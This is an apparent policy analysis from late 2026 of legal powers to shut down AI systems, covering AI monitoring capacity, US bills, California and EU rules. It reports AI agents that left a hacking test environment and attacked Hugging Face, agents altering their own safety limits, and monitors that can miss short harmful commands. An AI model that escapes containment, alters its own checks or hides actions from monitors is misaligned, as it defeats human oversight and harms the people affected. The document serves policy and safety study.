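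Evaluators also need time. If a full check takes two weeks and a system updates every week, the version in use will always be about two updates ahead of the last fully checked version. Running several checks at once doesn't remove the delay. The developer can shorten the check, release updates less often, or give small updates a short check and hold larger ones until the full check is done. Testing agents that work for days takes days, so the delay is likely to grow as systems become more capable. The need for evaluation time is a narrower reason to slow down than those behind calls to pace AI development as a whole, and a company can act on it alone.

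After its own incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests until it had tightened internet access, added monitoring during the tests and reconsidered their design. It could resume most of its evaluation work by October 1 (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A pause of this length is evidently practical for a government institute, but a company with customers and competitors would find it more expensive.

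### Whether AI monitors can keep up

People can't read everything that AI systems produce, so other AI systems have to do much of the reading. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million records. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Reviewing those at five minutes each would have taken people about 380 working years.

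The search found the four known cases and no others of similar severity, which is some evidence of good recall. A search that catches half of such cases would have a 6% chance of finding all four, but one that catches 80% would have a 41% chance, so this search may well have missed some. The known cases may also have helped the engineers design the search, and Claude could share blind spots with the Claude models it was reviewing.

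Supporters of AI monitoring can point out that monitors improve along with the systems they watch. A monitor's task is also easier in one respect, because it needs to notice only one mistake in a long plan, while the agent has to hide every step. AISI's results fit this argument, since the most complicated escapes were almost always noticed. Long reasoning also remained hard to control. Monitoring is therefore likely to stay useful against the longest and most elaborate misbehaviour, which probably includes many of the worst cases.

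The argument is weaker for short actions. A better monitor can't read reasoning that the model never wrote, and one harmful command may look just like a harmless one. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with capability. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak of OpenAI as saying that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now". AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. On present evidence, AI monitors are falling behind on short tasks. Developers should require approval before short, dangerous actions instead of relying on an alarm afterwards.

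Human judgement adds little to the first reading of millions of records, but it is still valuable where the question is unclear. People can ask whether the search covered all the records, which Anthropic's agents had failed to establish. They also have to decide whether the planted cases resemble real misbehaviour and whether a strange new habit matters. Staff who read a few dozen complete records each month, including some that raised no alarm, would stay familiar with how the system normally works. They would rarely find a serious failure this way, but while the monitor could still catch most failures, they might notice that the system's reasoning had become shorter or vaguer since the last update.

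## Who has the legal power to order a shutdown

A developer that finds a fault can stop its own system. The law matters when the developer doesn't want to stop it, or never made sure that it could. Fire safety laws require owners to fit exits, allow an official to order everyone out, and provide for inspections to check that the doors open. A law on stopping AI could likewise require developers to be able to stop their systems, and name the official who may order a stop and someone to check that the stop works. Most current proposals include only some of these provisions.

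### The June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026, the US government stopped two advanced AI models without a law written for that purpose. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for federal agencies to assess new models and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing before release. Later that month, after researchers found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring export licences for them. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights.

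The department can send such an "is-informed" letter to a single company, which must comply as soon as it has notice. Nobody has to pass a law, publish a rule or hold a hearing, so this was a quick way to stop a model.

But export law governs what foreigners may receive. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the directive to June 12 and says it blocked access for people who were not US citizens. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationalities at scale. A company that could check them might have kept serving Americans, however dangerous the models were.

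Anthropic had little recourse, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court. A company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution. The models returned on July 1, after 19 days, which is less time than a lawsuit usually takes but a long outage for a customer whose product relied on one of them. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, even though the executive order ruled one out.

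### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, on July 23. Rep. Ted Lieu's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), gives two recent events as reasons for the bill: OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and the Commerce Department's "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic.

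The bill covers a company if it runs an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power at current cloud prices, offers such technology to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill therefore doesn't cover a shop with a refund agent, but it probably covers the developer of the model behind the agent. It also leaves out a laboratory that has trained a very powerful model but sold nothing, which is a serious gap because models can do harm before release. The secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year, so the gap might not last.

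Within the same 90 days, the secretary would issue a rule requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off all its users, cut off particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as throttling a system or moving its customers to an earlier version. But the government's voluntary standards on how to shut a system down aren't due until 180 days after the law takes effect, three months after the rule is due.

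The secretary could order a company to act after a "covered incident", which means any of these:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitor or a shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

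Only the item on deaths and damage requires harm. An agent that changed its own safety restrictions without permission would count as out of control even if it hurt nobody. This broad definition suits self-modifying systems because people can act while a fault is still small, but it also covers many minor faults. If the refund agent rewrote the rule that capped its refunds, the developer would arguably have to report this within 15 days of learning about it, and the secretary could issue an order. The main protection against an absurd order is that it must be proportionate to the incident. The definition may also be too narrow, since an owner who lets an agent improve its own procedures may have authorised the change in advance.

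Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would then have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and operating records, and notify users as far as practicable. For a self-modifying agent, the company should also preserve its memory and tools, because the coding agent that became much more likely to write malware had changed only its notes.

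Once the company confirmed that it had complied, the government would have to verify this through an audit, an inspection or a similar check. This is one of the bill's best features, but the check comes after the emergency, and the bill doesn't require companies to rehearse a shutdown beforehand.

A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. The larger fine would be a heavy penalty for a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, which takes about 15 days to earn $20 million. But a company that earns $36.5 billion a year from its models, or $100 million a day, would lose five times as much by obeying an order to shut them all down as it would by paying the fine. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which is probably the more serious threat for the largest companies.

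A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and the request would not suspend the order. The secretary would have five days to reply, and not replying would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiration date for an order.

The bill's text casts doubt on the announcement's claim that the bill addresses both of the events mentioned there. Before the June withdrawal, researchers had found a weakness in the models' safeguards, which is not a covered incident. In July, OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, and the bill excludes whatever happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Its definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which the agents had left, so the government could argue that the exclusion no longer applied. But the bill doesn't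 define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applied. The bill could settle this by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a system gets out of its test environment.

### The FRONTIER Act

The other main bill introduced that day was the FRONTIER Act, identified as H.R. 9925 in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). It covers safety plans, incident reports and outside verification as well as emergencies. Under the July text, the commerce secretary may suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come about in one of several listed ways, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model's escape from control.

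| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who gives the order | Homeland Security secretary | Commerce secretary |
| Earliest point for an order | After a covered incident | Before any harm, if catastrophe is imminent |
| Power to halt training | Not among the listed actions | Yes |
| Length of an order | No limit given | Up to 45 days, then renewable orders of up to 90 |
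| Penalty for defying it | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day for each violation; up to 10 years in prison if wilful |
| Explicit duty to be able to stop | Yes | No |
| Government must verify the stop | Yes | No |

The FRONTIER Act's power could be used earlier than the other bill's, but only against a much larger danger. The Hugging Face attack did little economic damage and would probably not have justified an order. Amodei fears that more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would justify an order if officials saw it coming. The FRONTIER Act also suits the June case better than the other bill does, because a model with weak safeguards and strong hacking skills might pose an imminent risk before anyone misuses it.

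An order under the July text also covers modified versions of the named model and models trained on it. Without this rule, a company could update the model and argue that the order named a different one. It is less clear whether an order would cover a successor that the model only helped to build, for example by writing its training code.

A good law would combine the two bills, because an order is of little use if the company never built the means to obey it. They don't fit together as written, because the July text makes its own procedure the only way for the federal government to suspend a model over imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to it. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't refer to it, but a reference would be easy to add.

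The FRONTIER Act has changed since July. In August, Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam wanted new rules on containing models and a committee vote on the bill in September. That month, Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) announced further pressure on House leaders. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a version released in November adds penalties for near misses, wider incident reporting and guaranteed access for verifiers inside companies. It also makes the federal rules a minimum that states may exceed, whereas the July text would have barred new state laws on several of the same subjects. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the revised bill would still let the government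 block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards.

Neither bill has become law. Both will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first, so supporters will probably have to reintroduce them. The bills will compete with the SAFE AI Act, which three representatives outlined on November 19. That act would let the government stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

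### California's path from a veto to a shutdown power

In 2024, two years before Congress considered a shutdown duty, California's legislature passed one in SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Before starting to train a large model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The same criticism applies to the $100 million threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act.

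CSIS calls the shutdown duty one of the bill's most controversial provisions and notes that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained it. Its analysis, which covered the period up to June 2026, concluded that the idea had lost support. Incidents that summer soon revived support for it.

California's existing law, SB 53 (2025), mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) points out that nobody is sure whether the Hugging Face attack met the law's threshold for a report, so the public has depended largely on what companies chose to disclose.

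On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order also convened experts to explore how companies and the state could make sure someone could shut down a dangerous model.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises its proposals. Companies would have to develop verified procedures for containing their models and, if necessary, shutting them down. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. Independent testers would examine models during training, development and deployment. These proposals are more complete than either federal bill because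 testing would start before an emergency, but they still need a definition of "emergency", which the summary does not give.

The report also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as a model designing its own successor "without human input". The cap may do very little if lawmakers adopt that description as the legal definition. Google DeepMind's researchers still guide the AI that helps build their models, and a company could stay outside the definition by having one employee approve each step. A better measure would be how much of the development work AI does, or how much it speeds up the arrival of new models, though companies would then argue about the measurements.

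On December 7, lawmakers introduced several bills to follow up on the report. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would let California's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain a serious incident or disclose information about it. The state would assign evaluators to work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on advanced AI research. Research spending is a better test than revenue for catching a company that has built something dangerous but not yet sold it.

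Under AB 1, a developer would have to report an incident within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The AI Kill Switch Act allows 15 days. OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach, so either deadline would have been shorter, if the breach counted as a reportable incident. But the reports would go to American authorities, who would still have to warn the victim.

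A second bill, SB 27, would regulate the pace of AI development. *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026) reports that it would require more transparency and limit the computing resources companies can use. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the bill would limit the share of computing power companies can use for AI research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. The state could also set speed limits, or absolute limits on capability. One weakness of a proportional limit is that a company restricted to, say, 30% of its computing power could still do twice as much AI research if it doubled its chips. Mowshowitz endorses both bills but would have rejected one like SB 27 a year earlier, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively.

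KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package of bills that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on the recommendations after taking office in January.

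Because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, a state law of this kind could let California give orders to the people who run the models even if the machines were in Texas. But Congress could take this power away. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Unless the act also created a federal shutdown power, it could leave no US official with clear authority to order a shutdown.

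### Stop buttons in Europe and a refusal in Britain

The European Union's AI Act gives the ability to stop an AI system mainly to the people who use it. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can ignore or override its output, or interrupt the system with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure". For example, an employer that uses software to rank job applicants must assign this oversight to staff with suitable training and authority, who could stop the ranking without asking the software company or the government.

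Letting an employer's staff stop the system should be quicker than waiting for a minister, and the staff know the work. But they are also under pressure to finish it, and they can stop only their own employer's use of the system. If 5,000 employers use a faulty model, the other 4,999 continue using it. The duty also covers only the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which probably don't include a shop's refund agent.

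If a high-risk system breaks the rules, a national regulator can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it for refusing. These powers resemble those for recalling unsafe consumer products. They are much better suited to a hiring program that discriminates than to a group of agents breaking into a company's computers.

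The EU has also postponed its requirement for a stop function. The requirement was due to apply in August 2026 to most high-risk systems, including hiring software, and in August 2027 to those built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment in force since July 27 moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A hiring program that updates weekly could go through about 70 versions during the extra 16 months.

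Hale (2026) reported on September 14, in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, that the British government has rejected a kill switch altogether. According to the full headline, superintelligent systems "created in the US" would steamroll Britain anyway. On this argument, a national switch is of little use because it would stop Britain's own systems and leave the country exposed to foreign ones.

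That is true of a dangerous model running in an American data centre, but it is a weaker objection to more limited powers. British officials could still order a data centre in Britain to stop a job, or order a company to cut off a faulty agent in British hospitals. The objection is also a reason for countries to agree on shared rules, because every country without leading AI companies of its own has the same problem.

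### Political misuse and late review

A government that can switch off a company's main product can use that power to punish the company. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech by designating it a supply-chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the next month an appeals court upheld a parallel designation made under a different law. An official could use the AI Kill Switch Act as a pretext for punishing a company, because the Act's definition of lost control does not require harm, and most complex systems sometimes do things their developers did not intend.

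Supporters can reply that the government can already order a shutdown. In June it stopped two models with a letter, under a law that gave the company few ways to object. A law with defined grounds, written reasons and a right of appeal would be an improvement, but only if officials had to use it. Otherwise, they could choose whichever law had the weakest safeguards. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity rule should therefore be kept, though officials might avoid even that by giving a different reason for the order.

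The July text of the FRONTIER Act also protects companies by requiring an order to state the facts behind it, what the company can do to remove the risk, and when the order will end. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline for it. An expiry date would probably protect companies more than this report, because officials would regularly have to justify the shutdown again.

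A related complaint is that a company may have to shut down before any judge has considered the case. American law has long allowed this in emergencies. In 1908, in *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago*, the Supreme Court held that city officials could seize and destroy rotten poultry without a hearing, since the owner could sue afterwards. But a court must be available reasonably soon after the action. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, no court could stop a provisional order until a final one replaced it, which might take 45 days. Until then, the company could only get a hearing before an officer chosen by the commerce secretary, who issued the order.

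Quick review would help safety as well as companies. Suppose again that a company earns $100 million a day from its models, and that a shutdown costs roughly this much per day. If the models are dangerous, they will cause $10 billion of damage. A week's shutdown costs $700 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 7%. A 45-day shutdown costs $4.5 billion, so the chance must be above 45%. An official who knows that a judge will correct a mistake within a week can therefore act on much weaker evidence.

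Government orders will often be too slow, even when no court has to approve them. The Homeland Security secretary has to learn of an incident, confirm it and consult two other officials. Knight Capital lost most of its money in 45 minutes. A company's own staff and automatic stops have to handle emergencies that fast. A government order is more useful when a company has had time to act and refuses.

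### Users, foreign models and untested switches

A shutdown can also hurt people who had nothing to do with the fault. The AI Kill Switch Act addresses this only partly, by requiring the secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules and the company to warn users where practicable. But a warning is of little help to a hospital that has no substitute for the system, so the law could require essential services to keep a backup. The bill already permits another option, which is an order that cuts off only the users or functions involved in an incident.

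Supporters argue that a reliable way to shut down AI systems can benefit the industry too. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network compares it to the brakes that let people drive cars fast, and expects developers with good controls to release products sooner and win more customers. He may well be right, but faster releases would offset some of the added safety, as in the earlier example based on Jones's model.

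The hardest objection to answer is that an order cannot reach a foreign developer or recall weights that people have already downloaded. Neither US bill solves this, though the AI Kill Switch Act may cover some foreign models, because its definition doesn't require a company to have trained the model it runs. An American cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting an expensive foreign model might have to be able to stop it. The Act would not cover smaller hosts or private copies. SB 1047 would have imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power, and a future law could do the same, but this would work only for models that need a large data centre, not for those that fit on a few machines in an office.

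This limits what a shutdown law can achieve, but it isn't a reason to go without one. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an American company's own systems, where an official could have sent an order and an inspector. The law would be weakest against copies that nobody controls, which is another reason for strict checks before a developer publishes a model's weights.

Bureau of AI raises a more practical problem. Officials will have to judge under pressure what counts under terms such as "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger." A list of exact triggers wouldn't solve this, because it would miss failures nobody had foreseen. But regulators could publish worked examples, such as an agent that uses stolen credentials outside its test environment, or a harmless mistake that clearly doesn't justify an order.

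Officials could also make shutdown rehearsals part of their inspections. Once a year, an inspector could arrive without notice, ask a developer to cut off one minor model for five minutes, and record how long the developer took to do it and which customers lost a service they needed.
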